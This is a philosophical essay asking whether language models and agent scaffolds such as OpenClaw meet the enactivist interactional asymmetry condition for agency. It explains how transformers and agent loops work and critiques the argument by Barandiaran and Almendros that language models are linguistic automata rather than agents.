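# Do language models and agent scaffolds meet the interactional asymmetry condition for agency?

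## The question and the background it needs

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed interactional asymmetry in *Defining Agency* (2009) as one of three conditions that anything must meet to count as an agent. It requires a system, and not only its surroundings, to be an active source of their interaction. They had bacteria, robots and people in mind. The question now arises whether language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, meet this condition, and whether agent scaffolds, the software that runs such models as "AI agents", do. The answer is much less obvious for these systems than for a bacterium.

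A chatbot responds only when someone sends it a message, but some programs also run a language model on a timer. One is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs in the background on a person's own computer and connects a language model to that person's mail, calendar and messaging accounts. In the version of spring 2026, OpenClaw ran the model every thirty minutes by default, whether or not anyone had written to it. The sample checklist in the documentation includes a scan of the inboxes for anything urgent and a light daytime check-in with the owner. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code word and the program discards the reply. Otherwise the program sends the model's message, provided the owner has chosen a destination. By November 2026 the developers had moved this timer into a general scheduler, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains, but a new installation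 still gets a job named "Proactive check" with the same half-hour default.

Some of these agents also post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of the network, an agent's owner installs an instruction file, and the agent then fetches a page of steps from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes and follows them. It checks the feed and may comment or write a post. The file instructs each agent to "be the friend who shows up," though to a visitor the agents look like users who drop in when they feel like it.

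The difference between the silent chatbot and the half-hourly agent might matter because people tend to reserve the word "agent" for things that start something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports wide agreement that agency involves initiation by the agent, and a long dispute about what initiation is. Many philosophers take it to be causation by the agent's own desires, beliefs or intentions. Others hold that the power to start something is basic, and that an agent may use it for no reason at all. On either view, the timer looks at first like a step towards agency because nobody typed a message, although somebody installed the timer and OpenClaw passed its prompt to the model as a user message, much like one from a person. Judging how much these facts matter requires an account of what it takes for a system to do something by itself.

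### Agency according to enactivism

The 2009 proposal belongs to enactivism, the view that mind arises from the activity of self-maintaining systems in their environments. A living cell has to keep taking in food and getting rid of waste or it stops existing, and enactivists look for the roots of perception, purpose and eventually thought in that need.

Enactivism contrasts with the view that having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world. For example, you read that it will rain, you know that umbrellas keep rain off, and so you take an umbrella. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which applies the enactivist conditions to language models, concede that a model can draw this sort of inference and that it easily counts as an agent on the rival view. Whether a model is an agent therefore depends heavily on the choice of theory, and someone who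 rejects enactivism has less reason to care whether models meet the asymmetry condition. They still have some reason to care, because the idea that agents start things is much older and more widespread than enactivism.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde wrote their paper because they were dissatisfied with how loosely their own field used the word "agency". Existing definitions didn't make clear whether a small wheeled robot is an agent just because it can move around an arena, or whether the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease counts as agency. They relied on words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", which need explaining just as badly. The three therefore looked for a description that nobody would dispute, and settled on the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They drew three conditions from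 this description. There has to be a system (individuality), it has to be doing something by itself (interactional asymmetry), and it has to do so according to a norm (normativity). They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. Their model case is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient.

The individuality condition requires that a system distinguish itself from its environment through its own activity. A bacterium does this. Its metabolism makes the molecules that sustain the metabolism, as well as the membrane that keeps those molecules together, and any one of these processes runs down if it is cut off from the rest. By contrast, a desk with a lamp, a pen and a computer on it is a single workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that most robots have only this kind of unity, helped by the fact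 that their parts hold together mechanically. They argue that this isn't enough because it leads to a regress. If a thing is a single thing only because an observer treats it as one, then something must make the observer a single thing, and appealing to a second observer raises the same question again. That seems right as far as it goes, but it shows only that some individuals must draw their own boundaries. A critic could accept this and still doubt that every agent has to.

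Normativity is the condition that a system's interactions can succeed or fail by norms of its own. A planet does not meet it, because it cannot fail to follow the laws of motion. A bacterium does, because sugar feeds the processes that constitute it and certain other compounds destroy them. Which of the two it swims into makes a difference to the bacterium, whatever an observer would prefer. A Parkinson's tremor does not meet the condition. The patient is an individual and the movement comes from the patient's own body, but it does not succeed or fail by any norm the patient has. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude from the condition that a system that only optimises a function somebody else has fixed should not serve as a model of agency. They do not tie norms to survival alone, since a person can take over norms from society and then succeed or fail by them. They do not fully specify what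 "taking over" a norm involves, which makes the condition hard to apply to systems that developers train on human judgements of good and bad answers.

Interactional asymmetry concerns the remaining part of the example, the bacterium's swimming. The bacterium alters its own contact with the sugar by changing how often its flagella reverse direction, whereas a speck of dust in the same water goes where the current carries it.

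None of the three conditions mentions cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the proposal as requiring metabolic self-maintenance and infers that artificial systems cannot have even this minimal sort of agency. But the 2009 text states that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary, and it allows other self-sustaining networks, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, to play the part that metabolism plays in the bacterium. Barandiaran's recent restatement, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), gives a different reason for not starting from machines, which is that they need people to design them and keep them in existence. An artificial agent would therefore be hard to build on this account, but the account does not rule one out by definition.

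Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality and normativity conditions, and they prefer to call such a model a linguistic automaton. They are more guarded about interactional asymmetry, which they say models fail "partially". Their hesitation concerns how a model produces text and what engineers have built around it.

### How a language model runs

A language model is a trained network that gives probabilities for the next token of a text. A token is a short chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Barandiaran and Almendros take GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as their worked example. Later models are larger and also handle images and sound, but they keep the same basic design. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and "Elephants don't play" comes to five of them. The network converts each token into a list of 12,288 numbers,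 which amounts to a position in a space where related words lie close together, and adds a signal for word order. It then passes the whole array through 96 blocks of calculation, one after another. Within each block, a step named attention relates every token to the others, and a further network transforms the result. At the end there is a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. In symbols, the network computes

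P(x₍ₜ₊₁₎ | x₁, …, xₜ; θ),

the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far, where θ stands for the weights, the 175 billion adjustable numbers inside GPT-3.

The program that runs the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. After "Elephants don't play", "chess" has a high probability ("Elephants Don't Play Chess" is the title of a well-known robotics paper) and "video" has a lower one. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This process, called autoregression, repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

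The model's context is everything it receives when it computes the next token: the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any tool results and the model's own earlier output. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens, and current models can take in far more. In a chat, the program sends the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the chatbot can refer back to something from ten minutes ago.

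The weights come from training. At the start they are random, and the network's best guess after "Elephants don't play" might be "purple". An algorithm measures how far the guess is from the word that follows in the training text, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3 was trained this way on about 300 billion tokens. Developers usually add further rounds of training that reinforce outputs selected using human ratings or automatic checks. After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model, so conversations don't change them. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. The model's context serves the same purpose as his notes.

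Between the last token of one answer and the arrival of the next message, a chatbot does no computation for that conversation, so its silence is not waiting.

### Scaffolds and tool calls

Early products built on language models mostly followed the pattern that *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes as "one prompt in, one answer out". To get more out of a model, engineers put it inside an agent scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output, stores its memory and determines when to stop. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a scaffold is needed because the model alone is a "stateless inference engine", so anything that must persist between calls has to be stored elsewhere. The survey describes an agent at time t as the model's weights θₜ and the scaffold Σₜ, and treats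 the agent's behaviour as the joint product of both.

A model only outputs tokens, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. It can output a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that specifies an operation and its details, such as a search for unread mail since nine o'clock. The scaffold detects the format, runs the search, appends the messages it finds to the context and runs the model again. This repeated cycle is called the agent loop. The next output might be another tool call, to reply to one of the senders, and the scaffold then sends the reply. According to *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which extends this design from coding assistants to robots, the loop usually ends when the model produces a response without a tool call and the scaffold treats the task as finished.

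Usage in this area is unsettled. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" only for the software that keeps the loop going and "scaffold" for the tools and memory attached to it. Both are ordinary software around the same model, and "scaffold" can refer to the two together. They also point out that today's agents owe much of their skill to training in which developers reward models for completing multi-step tasks with results that a program can check. A good part of an agent's competence therefore lies in the model's weights, and the same loop around GPT-3 would have achieved much less.

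### What engineers mean by "agent"

None of this settles whether such a system is an agent in the enactivist sense, although the industry calls it one. Engineers have long used the word more loosely. The standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues cite this among the definitions they found inadequate. Reid and colleagues require somewhat more, a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, and they find such loops in chess engines, self-driving cars and rule-based automation as well as in language-model agents. By "planning" they mean only output that one would associate with planning if a human had produced it, and they don't suggest human-like understanding or intent.

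This choice is sensible for their purpose, because an agent that deletes the wrong mailbox does the same damage whether or not it meets a philosopher's conditions. But it means we can't tell from the label "AI agent" whether the system does anything by itself.

An older definition from robotics, given by Tim Smithers in 1995, comes closer to the enactivist concern. He described agents as systems that can initiate and sustain an ongoing interaction with their environment as an essential part of their normal functioning. The spring 2026 version of OpenClaw seems to fit this definition fairly well when its timer is on. But the owner could switch the timer off by setting its interval to zero minutes, and then the same model with the same tools started nothing until a message or some other event arrived. It is not clear that changing one setting should be able to turn an agent into something else.

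## How interactional asymmetry is defined

Whether a timer can make something an agent depends on what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by an "active source" of an interaction. They begin with the fact that any individual exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings. This two-way influence, called coupling, is far too common to distinguish agents from other things. Two people standing at a bus stop, for example, warm each other slightly, but neither regulates the exchange of heat. *Interactive agential dynamics* (Brancazio, 2023) takes this example from earlier enactivist work. The asymmetry condition is an attempt to define what changes when one of the two people feels cold and steps closer.

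The obvious answer is that the person who steps closer causes the extra warmth. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde find it intuitively right that agents cause their own actions. But causation is hard to pin down in a system where everything affects everything else, so they consider two more precise versions of the answer, one about energy and one about statistical influence, and reject both as definitions.

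### Energy and influence

On the energy version, a system is the source of an interaction if it gathers and manages the energy for it. The idea comes from theoretical biology. A cell links chemical reactions that release energy to reactions that need it, which lets it do work that would not otherwise happen, such as pumping ions through its membrane. A cell that takes in water until it bursts, or drifts with the current in a pond, contributes no energy of its own. The energy version gives the intuitive result in these cases, since it counts the cell as the source of the pumping but not of the bursting or drifting.

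Defining interactional asymmetry by energy fails for a gliding bird. The wind supplies nearly all the energy, so by this definition the wind is the source of the interaction and the bird is merely carried, even though it controls its flight with very small movements. One might reply that a slight movement of the wing causes the bird to reach its target. Barandiaran and colleagues agree, but they point out that this reply uses a different notion of cause, in which the wing movement counts because of its effect on the course of the flight, regardless of how much energy went into it.

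Brancazio still uses energy to define agency, and proposes that, for the study of swarms and flocks, an agent is anything energetically responsible for its own movement. Many things qualify when energy is the only test, including Janus particles, microscopic beads with two different faces whose chemical reactions propel them through a liquid. Brancazio offers this as a working definition for research on interactions and leaves open what distinguishes cognitive agents from everything else, so it does not really compete with the 2009 proposal.

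The statistical version tests whether the system or its environment is the source of influence. A researcher records both over time and checks which changes come first and help to predict the others. If changes in the mechanisms that generate the system's behaviour reliably precede changes in the environment, the system is the source. One difficulty is that the usual measures assume that the data's statistical properties stay constant and that the relationships are roughly linear, and living systems often violate both assumptions.

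The other difficulty is that statistical measures can miss the difference between an action and an accident. Diving off a cliff into the sea and falling off it are physically almost the same, apart from a split second at the edge, because gravity, air friction and wind determine most of what happens to the body on the way down. A measure of influence taken over the whole drop would identify the environment as the main influence in both cases, even though the dive is an action and the fall is an accident. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls might reveal the difference. They object only to using statistical measures as the definition of interactional asymmetry, so the measures still have some value as evidence. They also call for work on how such measures relate to the notion they adopt instead.

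### Modulation

In both examples the environment does most of the work most of the time, and a small change on the agent's side decides how the interaction goes. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a change a modulation of the coupling. They regard this as a weaker notion than causation but a less troublesome one, and they express it in three equations:

(1) dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

(2) dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

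(3) Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's state. The left-hand sides of equations 1 and 2 are the rates at which these states change, and F and G are the rules that determine those rates. Both rules depend on both states, so agent and environment affect each other and neither has a special role. Q is all the conditions and constraints that shape the coupling, including those inside the agent. For someone on a cliff, Q would include gravity, the hardness of the rock and the length of the person's legs.

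The asymmetry is in equation 3. There, p is a subset of the conditions in Q, Δp is a change in those conditions, H is the rule by which the change depends on the agent's state S, and T is the interval during which the rule applies. The environment's state E does not appear in equation 3, and there is no matching equation in which the environment changes p.

Before the jump, the diver presses down on the rock and the rock pushes back, as equations 1 and 2 describe. Then the diver's muscles contract in a certain sequence. This change in S lasts a short time T and changes p, here the diver's contact with solid ground. Once contact is lost, the diver is in free fall, which equations 1 and 2 also describe. The environment dominates again for the rest of the drop, but under conditions the diver put in place. Someone who slips on a loose stone goes through much the same change in p, but the change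 does not come from that person's state in the way equation 3 requires. If the diver made the same movement ten metres back from the edge, it would produce a hop. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an action depends on its context, which is the rest of Q, and that it takes time.

Their condition is quite permissive. An agent only has to be able to modulate the coupling in some ways at certain times, and in the extreme case the ability to halt a coupling is enough. On this reading, a mussel that could only close its shell would qualify. Much of Q is also outside the agent's control (a diver cannot change gravity, for example), and other systems may alter it. The environment may even change p by accident, as a gust of wind at the cliff edge would. They say only that the environment "typically" does not do this, whereas an agent modulates its coupling "systematically and repeatedly".

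Neither expression has a stated threshold, and some cases are awkward. Nightfall systematically and repeatedly changes the light by which a person interacts with everything in a room, but the person can also change the light by switching on a lamp. Both sides therefore regularly modulate the same condition. This is probably harmless, since a person modulates many other conditions that the environment does not, but it means that one cannot apply the test by picking a single condition and asking which side changes it.

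The full definition of agency, later in the 2009 text, describes modulation as an alteration, dependent on S, in the constraints that determine the coupling. It also requires modulation to be adaptive, which means that it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. The asymmetry condition alone does not include this requirement, but later work sometimes combines the two. For example, *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) describes agents as sometimes modulating their coupling in order to preserve their individuality.

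### A heater that changes its own gain

Equation 3 seems to draw a sharp line between a change in a system's state and a change in the conditions of its coupling. A heater shows how sharp the line is. Suppose that a room loses one unit of heat an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The heater aims at 20°C and gives out k units an hour for every degree by which the room falls short. The number k is the heater's gain. The temperature settles where heat gained equals heat lost, which happens when

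shortfall = (20 − outside temperature) / (1 + k).

A heater with a fixed gain of 4 is an example of coupling without modulation. When it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 18°C, 2 degrees below the target, and the heater gives out 8 units an hour. When the outside temperature drops to 0°C, the room settles at 16°C and the heater gives out 16 units. The heater's output, which belongs to S, responds to the room temperature, which belongs to E. But it follows the same rule in both cases, because the gain is a condition in Q that never changes.

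A self-adjusting heater also starts with a gain of 4. It raises its gain to 9 if the room has been more than 3 degrees short for an hour, and lowers it back to 4 if the room has been less than 1.5 degrees short for an hour. On the cold day, the room begins to sink towards 16°C, the heater raises its gain, and the room recovers to 18°C. The heater has changed how much the weather affects the room. A ten-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by two degrees with a gain of 4, but by only one degree with a gain of 9. In equation 3, p is the gain and Δp is plus or minus 5. The heater modulates intermittently, since it may go for weeks without changing the gain.

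However, one can also describe the self-adjusting heater as having a fixed rule, like the other heater. If its state variables include the gain and the clock that counts the hour, a longer version of F can include the rules for raising and lowering the gain. Equation 3 is then unnecessary, and every temperature stays exactly the same. This redescription works for any parameter that changes by a definite rule depending on the system's own state, and taken literally, that is what equation 3 describes.

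Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that p can stand for very general constraints, not only parameters that one could turn into variables to restore the symmetry. Some of these constraints may be non-holonomic, a term from mechanics for constraints that one cannot integrate into a fixed equation between positions. Their example is the diver's relation to the cliff edge. The rock stops the diver's feet from going lower but not from leaving the surface, so it does not fix the diver's height the way a wire fixes the path of a bead threaded on it.

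This answer is probably not enough. It shows that one cannot always eliminate a constraint by integrating it, but redescription doesn't require integration. A computer simulation of the dive can include a variable with the values "standing" and "falling" and a rule for switching between them. The answer also doesn't cover the heater's gain, because the gain is an ordinary number.

In their conclusion, they call it a potential problem that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a modulated parameter or as one more coupled variable, and they say that a principled criterion would be highly desirable. They mention one candidate, which is to compare the complexity of the mechanisms that generate the behaviour with the complexity of the coupling. But they think that progress will most probably require connecting asymmetry with norms. A change would then count as modulation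 because of its effect on the system, judged by the system's own norms. The heater has no such norms, so its change of gain would not count. Asymmetry would then no longer be a separate test, because one could not finally say whether a system meets it without first deciding whether the system has norms.

Whether the gain is a parameter or a variable may be a matter of convention, but whether a change came from the heater or from somebody else is not, as long as the boundary between them stays fixed. If the owner of the fixed heater gets up on the cold day and turns a dial from 4 to 9, the temperatures may again be the same. But this time the change depends on the owner's state, and relabelling the heater's variables doesn't alter that.

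The individuality condition is meant to settle where the boundary between agent and environment lies. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) instead lets the observer specify the two first, then locates agency in the properties of the asymmetry between them. This is convenient for measurement, but Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would object that an observer who draws the boundary can make almost anything count as the source of almost anything.

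### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply all three conditions to five examples, and their verdicts clarify what they mean by asymmetry more than the equations do.

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | No: the cell's organisation does not cause the flow | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
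| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body produces and maintains its organisation | Yes: the person is the energetic and dynamic source of the movement | No: the movement answers to no norm of the person's | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes: it is an organism that produces and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the coupling | Yes: the warmth keeps the kitten's temperature within viable limits | No |
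| Bacterium swimming towards food, in a way that depends on its metabolism | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, including its membrane | Yes: it is the energetic and dynamic source of the movement | Yes: the swimming serves its self-maintenance | Yes |

The tremor meets the asymmetry condition although it serves no norm and the patient would rather be without it. A system can therefore be the source of an interaction without wanting or achieving anything. The kitten does not meet the condition, because its mother, who moves it closer, is the source of the interaction. The interaction still satisfies a norm of the kitten's own, since the kitten needs to stay warm to live. Likewise, a surgeon is the source of an operation that satisfies the patient's own norm.

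The verdict on the kitten would presumably change if it crawled towards its mother, because it would then itself be modulating the coupling. The same presumably holds if it cried until she came, since it would be changing the conditions of its own warmth through another agent, which the definition does not seem to rule out. The 2009 text discusses neither case.

In the asymmetry column, the tremor and the swimming both pass because the system is the "energetic and dynamic source" of the movement. This is a little surprising, since the gliding bird was supposed to have shown a few pages earlier that energy does not define asymmetry. The bacterium would pass anyway, because it also modulates its contact with the food. The tremor is less clear, because a shaking hand affects the cup it is holding more or less steadily, which looks more like the output of the fixed heater than like a change of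 gain. On a strict reading of equation 3, one could argue that the tremor modulates nothing.

### When one part does the driving

Another reason to doubt the verdict on the tremor is that Barandiaran and colleagues also say an internal module must not drive an agent to act. If a local mechanism triggers the movement in isolation, the system as a whole is following that mechanism, much as it might follow a push from outside. They explain in a footnote to the full definition that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the rest as an external constraint. Even if the subsystem is inside the agent's body, the agent has no influence over it. Modulation must therefore emerge from the organisation of the whole system, not from a central controller.

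The self-adjusting heater fails this test badly. Its rule for changing the gain depends only on the room temperature and a clock. If someone moved the circuit that applies the rule to a box on the wall and wired it to the heater, the heater would work as before.

But the tremor should fail as well. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, attributes it to the dysfunction of one of the body's subsystems, and the ban on modules seems to exclude movements with that kind of origin. Perhaps the table uses a looser version of asymmetry, which requires only that the movement come from the body, while the ban belongs to the stricter version in the full definition. That is a charitable guess, and nothing in the 2009 text confirms it. Anyone who applies the condition to a new case has to decide which version to use, and for a system built from separable components, that choice could easily determine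 whether the system meets the condition.

The ban also creates a problem for living things, because organisms are full of mechanisms that work on their own. Barandiaran and colleagues ask at the end of their paper what to make of a reflex, which is adaptive even though it operates independently of the rest of the organism, but they leave the question open. The same question arises even for bacteria. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, the pathway from the receptors to the flagella works the same way whatever the state of the cell's metabolism, while in metabolism-based chemotaxis the metabolism influences the swimming. The bacterium in the table uses metabolism-based chemotaxis, so it does not raise this question.

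Egbert's (2018) *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* is the most direct attempt to apply the definition to something artificial. It examines a computer simulation of a simple robot. A medium that changes with use links the robot's sensors to its motors, so recurring patterns of sensing and moving tend to become entrenched, rather like habits. Some of these patterns maintain themselves. Egbert argues that certain structures of this sort qualify as autonomous individuals, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their viability. He compares this adaptation with the two kinds of chemotaxis to establish what sort of adaptation it is.

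The candidate for agency here is the pattern of behaviour, not the robot. If Egbert is right, something that has no metabolism and exists only in a simulation can come close to meeting the conditions, which the 2009 proposal allowed in principle. The study is mainly interpretive, since the simulation shows what the patterns do and Egbert has to argue that this amounts to individuality and adaptation. His discussion of the definition concentrates on how asymmetry and normativity interact, which the 2009 authors hoped would solve the redescription problem.

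### Starting, sustaining and modulating

A "source of activity" might be something that starts an interaction, keeps it going or changes its course. Something can do one of these without doing the others. The diver starts the fall, but gravity sustains it. The wind sustains the bird's glide, and the bird could have been gliding for an hour without starting anything new. The bacterium does not start its interaction with the surrounding liquid, because the two are in contact whether it swims or not, but it alters that interaction by swimming.

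The definition requires only that a system modulate its interactions, so it is weaker in this respect than Smithers's definition, which required both starting and sustaining them. Equation 3 has no separate term for starting an interaction. Starting one counts when it changes the conditions of the coupling, as the diver's jump does, and stopping one counts for the same reason. But a system that never started an interaction could still meet the condition by changing the course of interactions that others had started.

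An outside trigger therefore does not disqualify a system. Barandiaran's 2025 restatement gives an example, though for a different purpose. Slightly longer days in spring set billions of migratory birds in flight. The longer days alone explain very little of the migration, because the birds' own organisation turns the change in light into a journey. Barandiaran adds that a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can send people off to another country, whereas pushing the same bodies there would take at least a billion joules. If the birds are agents, then whether a system starts an interaction is a poor test of whether it is an agent.

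Starting something is not sufficient either. An alarm clock rings at seven without anyone touching it. Equation 3, read literally, even covers the clock, because a change in its internal state changes its effect on the sleeper. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde would have to exclude it by the ban on isolated modules or by the other two conditions. So when the owner of an OpenClaw installation switches off the timer, this changes what starts the model's runs but does not by itself determine whether the system meets the asymmetry condition. That depends on what changes the terms of the interaction during a run, and on which side of the boundary the change comes from.

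Sustaining is no better as a test. A tornado sustains itself while the weather allows, but, as Barandiaran notes, it disappears when the pressure or temperature changes, and it can do nothing to prevent this.

### Later readings

The condition is still difficult to state. In *Situated Agency* (2014), the psychologist McGann says that it seems crucial to any description of agency but is "rather a tricky one at the best of times". He takes it to be essentially about responsibility. An event that just happens to involve an identifiable individual is not agency. The agent must be able to shape the interaction, not only benefit from good luck.

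McGann also draws a conclusion that the 2009 paper leaves mostly implicit. If agency is the modulation of a coupling, it takes place between the agent and its surroundings rather than inside the agent, and the surroundings partly define what the action is. For example, the same contraction of the diver's legs is a dive at the edge and a hop further back. This makes it harder to tell whether something is an agent by inspecting it in isolation, although finding out where a modulation comes from still requires looking inside it.

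He then raises a problem about social life. From the 1940s onwards, the psychologist Roger Barker and his colleagues observed daily life in a small American town. They found that they could predict some aspects of children's behaviour better from whether a child was in a drugstore, an arithmetic class or a basketball game than from the particular child's tendencies. Barker called such places and their routines behaviour settings. Another example is a committee meeting, which has rules about what members may do. If somebody breaks them, the others step in at once. Here the environment shapes the person's interactions regularly and on purpose, which the 2009 definition says it "typically" does not do.

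McGann suggests that interactional asymmetry is not necessarily zero-sum. An institution might act through its meetings while each member also acts in them, because the two act on different scales. He compares this to how a person understands the behaviour of their own cells. He calls the idea speculation and does not claim that any particular institution is an agent. The idea is attractive because it preserves the agency of people in offices and classrooms, which would otherwise be in doubt. But if both sides can modulate, little remains of the asymmetry except the requirement that the system contribute some modulations of its own. That is close to the literal wording of the 2009 definition, which requires only some modulations at certain times.

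Other readers make the condition stricter. Tomczyk describes an agent as making changes that work to its own advantage and says that it must acquire and store the energy to do so. This restores the energy requirement that the gliding bird example was meant to remove, and it makes the system's interests part of asymmetry. A tremor could never meet the condition on this reading, since it brings the patient no advantage, and asymmetry would no longer be separate from norms, as it is in the table.

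In 2009 Barandiaran and his colleagues looked for something less problematic than causation, but in 2025 he calls the requirement the "causal asymmetry condition". The individual must be the source of its interaction with the environment, and otherwise it is a "patient", a passive receiver of influences. He illustrates this with the difference between jumping and being pushed by the wind. He still treats modulation as the mark of the simplest agents, such as a protocell whose membrane regulates the intake of food and the output of waste. But he also grants a tornado "a genuine causal asymmetry" because of the changes it produces in its surroundings, such as destruction, while denying that it is a full-fledged agent. A system with large effects on its surroundings could therefore meet the condition as he words it in 2025 but fail the 2009 version, which requires the system to change the conditions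 under which it interacts with them.

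## The enactivist case that language models are automata

Barandiaran and Almendros put the first version of *Transforming Agency* online in July 2024. A journal published the article in 2025, and they revised the online text in March 2026. Most of it explains how language models work and how they change what people can do. The case that models are not agents takes only a few pages, and interactional asymmetry gets one paragraph, in which Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the condition and then take some of this back. Split into numbered steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

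1. A system meets the condition if it originates its actions, which it does by modulating its interaction with its environment.
2. ChatGPT has no internal state.
3. A prompt from outside sets it going.
4. From there it follows a fixed, though probabilistic, path to the next output.
5. It has no norms of its own to guide the interaction.
6. ChatGPT is therefore reactive, and is not the source of its interaction with its environment.
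7. But autoregression returns each output to the model as input, and in the right setting, above all inside an agent scaffold, this increases the asymmetry on the model's side.
8. Language models therefore fail the condition only partially.

They do not say whether any of premises 2 to 5 would be enough without the others.

They also compare a model answering a prompt to a ball that somebody has pushed down a hill. But they say well-made extensions let models partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape they roll through", because the text a model writes now affects what it does later. In the terms of the 2009 equations, any rolling ball is coupled to the hill, but one that reshapes the hill also changes the conditions of that coupling. If the comparison is accurate, accepting step 7 means granting that models in scaffolds have some of exactly what the condition requires, a larger concession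 than the word "partially" suggests.

Barandiaran and Almendros never explain that word. It could mean that a bare model fails the condition while a model in a scaffold meets it, or that every model meets it to some small degree. Their abstract suggests a third reading, since it describes the failure as not being "the origin and sustained source" of the interaction. Being the source means starting the interaction and keeping it going, whereas the 2009 definition requires only modulation. A system could fail in this way and still fully meet the 2009 condition.

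### What the premises establish

For the same reason, premise 3 adds little to the argument. Longer days trigger migration in birds, but the birds are still the ones that migrate. If an outside trigger doesn't disqualify the birds as agents, a prompt can't by itself disqualify a model.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Equation 3 of the 2009 definition also describes a definite rule, so modulation is compatible with following a rule, even one whose outcomes are somewhat random.

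Barandiaran and Almendros themselves give a good reason not to rely on premise 4. Later in the article, they criticise the phrase "stochastic parrot", a popular description of language models as systems that merely recombine words by probability. They point out that one can also describe a human being, at a low enough level, as a collection of dumb probabilistic processes. They argue that a complex system's properties depend on how its processes are organised and how it interacts with its surroundings. That seems right, but then we cannot conclude that a model is not the source of an interaction from its fixed and probabilistic path to the next token, because that path describes only the basic mechanism.

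Premise 2 is more serious. In equation 3, the change in the conditions depends on S, the state of the agent, so a model with no state cannot modulate anything. This argument would be complete without appealing to norms. But it relies on the very strong claim that the model has no state at all during the interaction. Barandiaran and Almendros support this claim by noting that the network stores nothing from one run to the next, though they also say that feeding the model's outputs back to it compensates for this. Whether the premise holds therefore depends partly on what a network keeps while it produces an answer, and partly on whether the text it has written counts as part of the system or of its environment.

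### Norms counted twice

Premise 5, the lack of norms, does not show that ChatGPT fails the asymmetry condition. In the 2009 table, a Parkinson's tremor meets that condition without following any norm of the patient's, so ChatGPT might also meet it even if it has no norms.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system *modulates* its coupling when it changes the conditions of that coupling, and *regulates* it when it does so to satisfy a norm. The asymmetry condition requires only modulation, while the norm falls under normativity. The absence of norms therefore implies that a model doesn't regulate its coupling, but not that it doesn't modulate it.

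Barandiaran and Almendros do not distinguish the two words when they summarise the 2009 proposal. In their version, a system first individuates itself, its individuation then defines a set of norms, and it "asymmetrically regulates" its coupling according to these norms. On this wording, the tremor and everything else without norms would fail the asymmetry condition.

The 2009 paper gives some support to this reading of the condition, since it suggests that norms would help determine which changes count as modulation. But this reading counts the absence of norms twice, under normativity and under asymmetry, so the claim that models fail two conditions and part of a third makes the evidence look broader than it is.

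On the enactivist account, a language model that fully met the asymmetry condition would still not be an agent, because each condition is necessary and it would fail others. Barandiaran and Almendros say at the end of their paragraph that models that rewrite their landscape are still not genuine agents, because they lack individuation and norms.

Their evidence that models lack norms of their own is of mixed quality. Their main point is that a model is not precarious. It does not fall apart if it does badly, and the function that training minimises comes from outside it. This is hard to dispute for the models they discuss. They add that a model can find errors in its earlier output when asked, but never notices them unprompted. That was a fair observation about the chatbots of 2023, but models trained to reason at length before answering now often go back and correct a step without being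 asked. An enactivist could still attribute this to the norms of the people who trained them.

### Whether there is a system to be the source

The best reply to the tremor example is that the patient is at least a living individual, so the movement can come from somebody. Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality a precondition for the other two conditions, because neither would make much sense without an individual to attribute it to. In their table, the gas in a container fails all three, and they give no separate reason why it fails asymmetry. If ChatGPT is no more of an individual than the gas, it cannot be the source of anything.

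Barandiaran and Almendros argue that it is hard to say what the system would be in the case of a language model. One candidate is the input, which the program turns into an array of numbers and passes through the network. Another is the network, which they describe as a set of operators that blindly transform whatever arrives. A third is the hardware, which is unaffected by the kind of processing it runs. People have to maintain all of this, and it works in an environment they have set up in advance.

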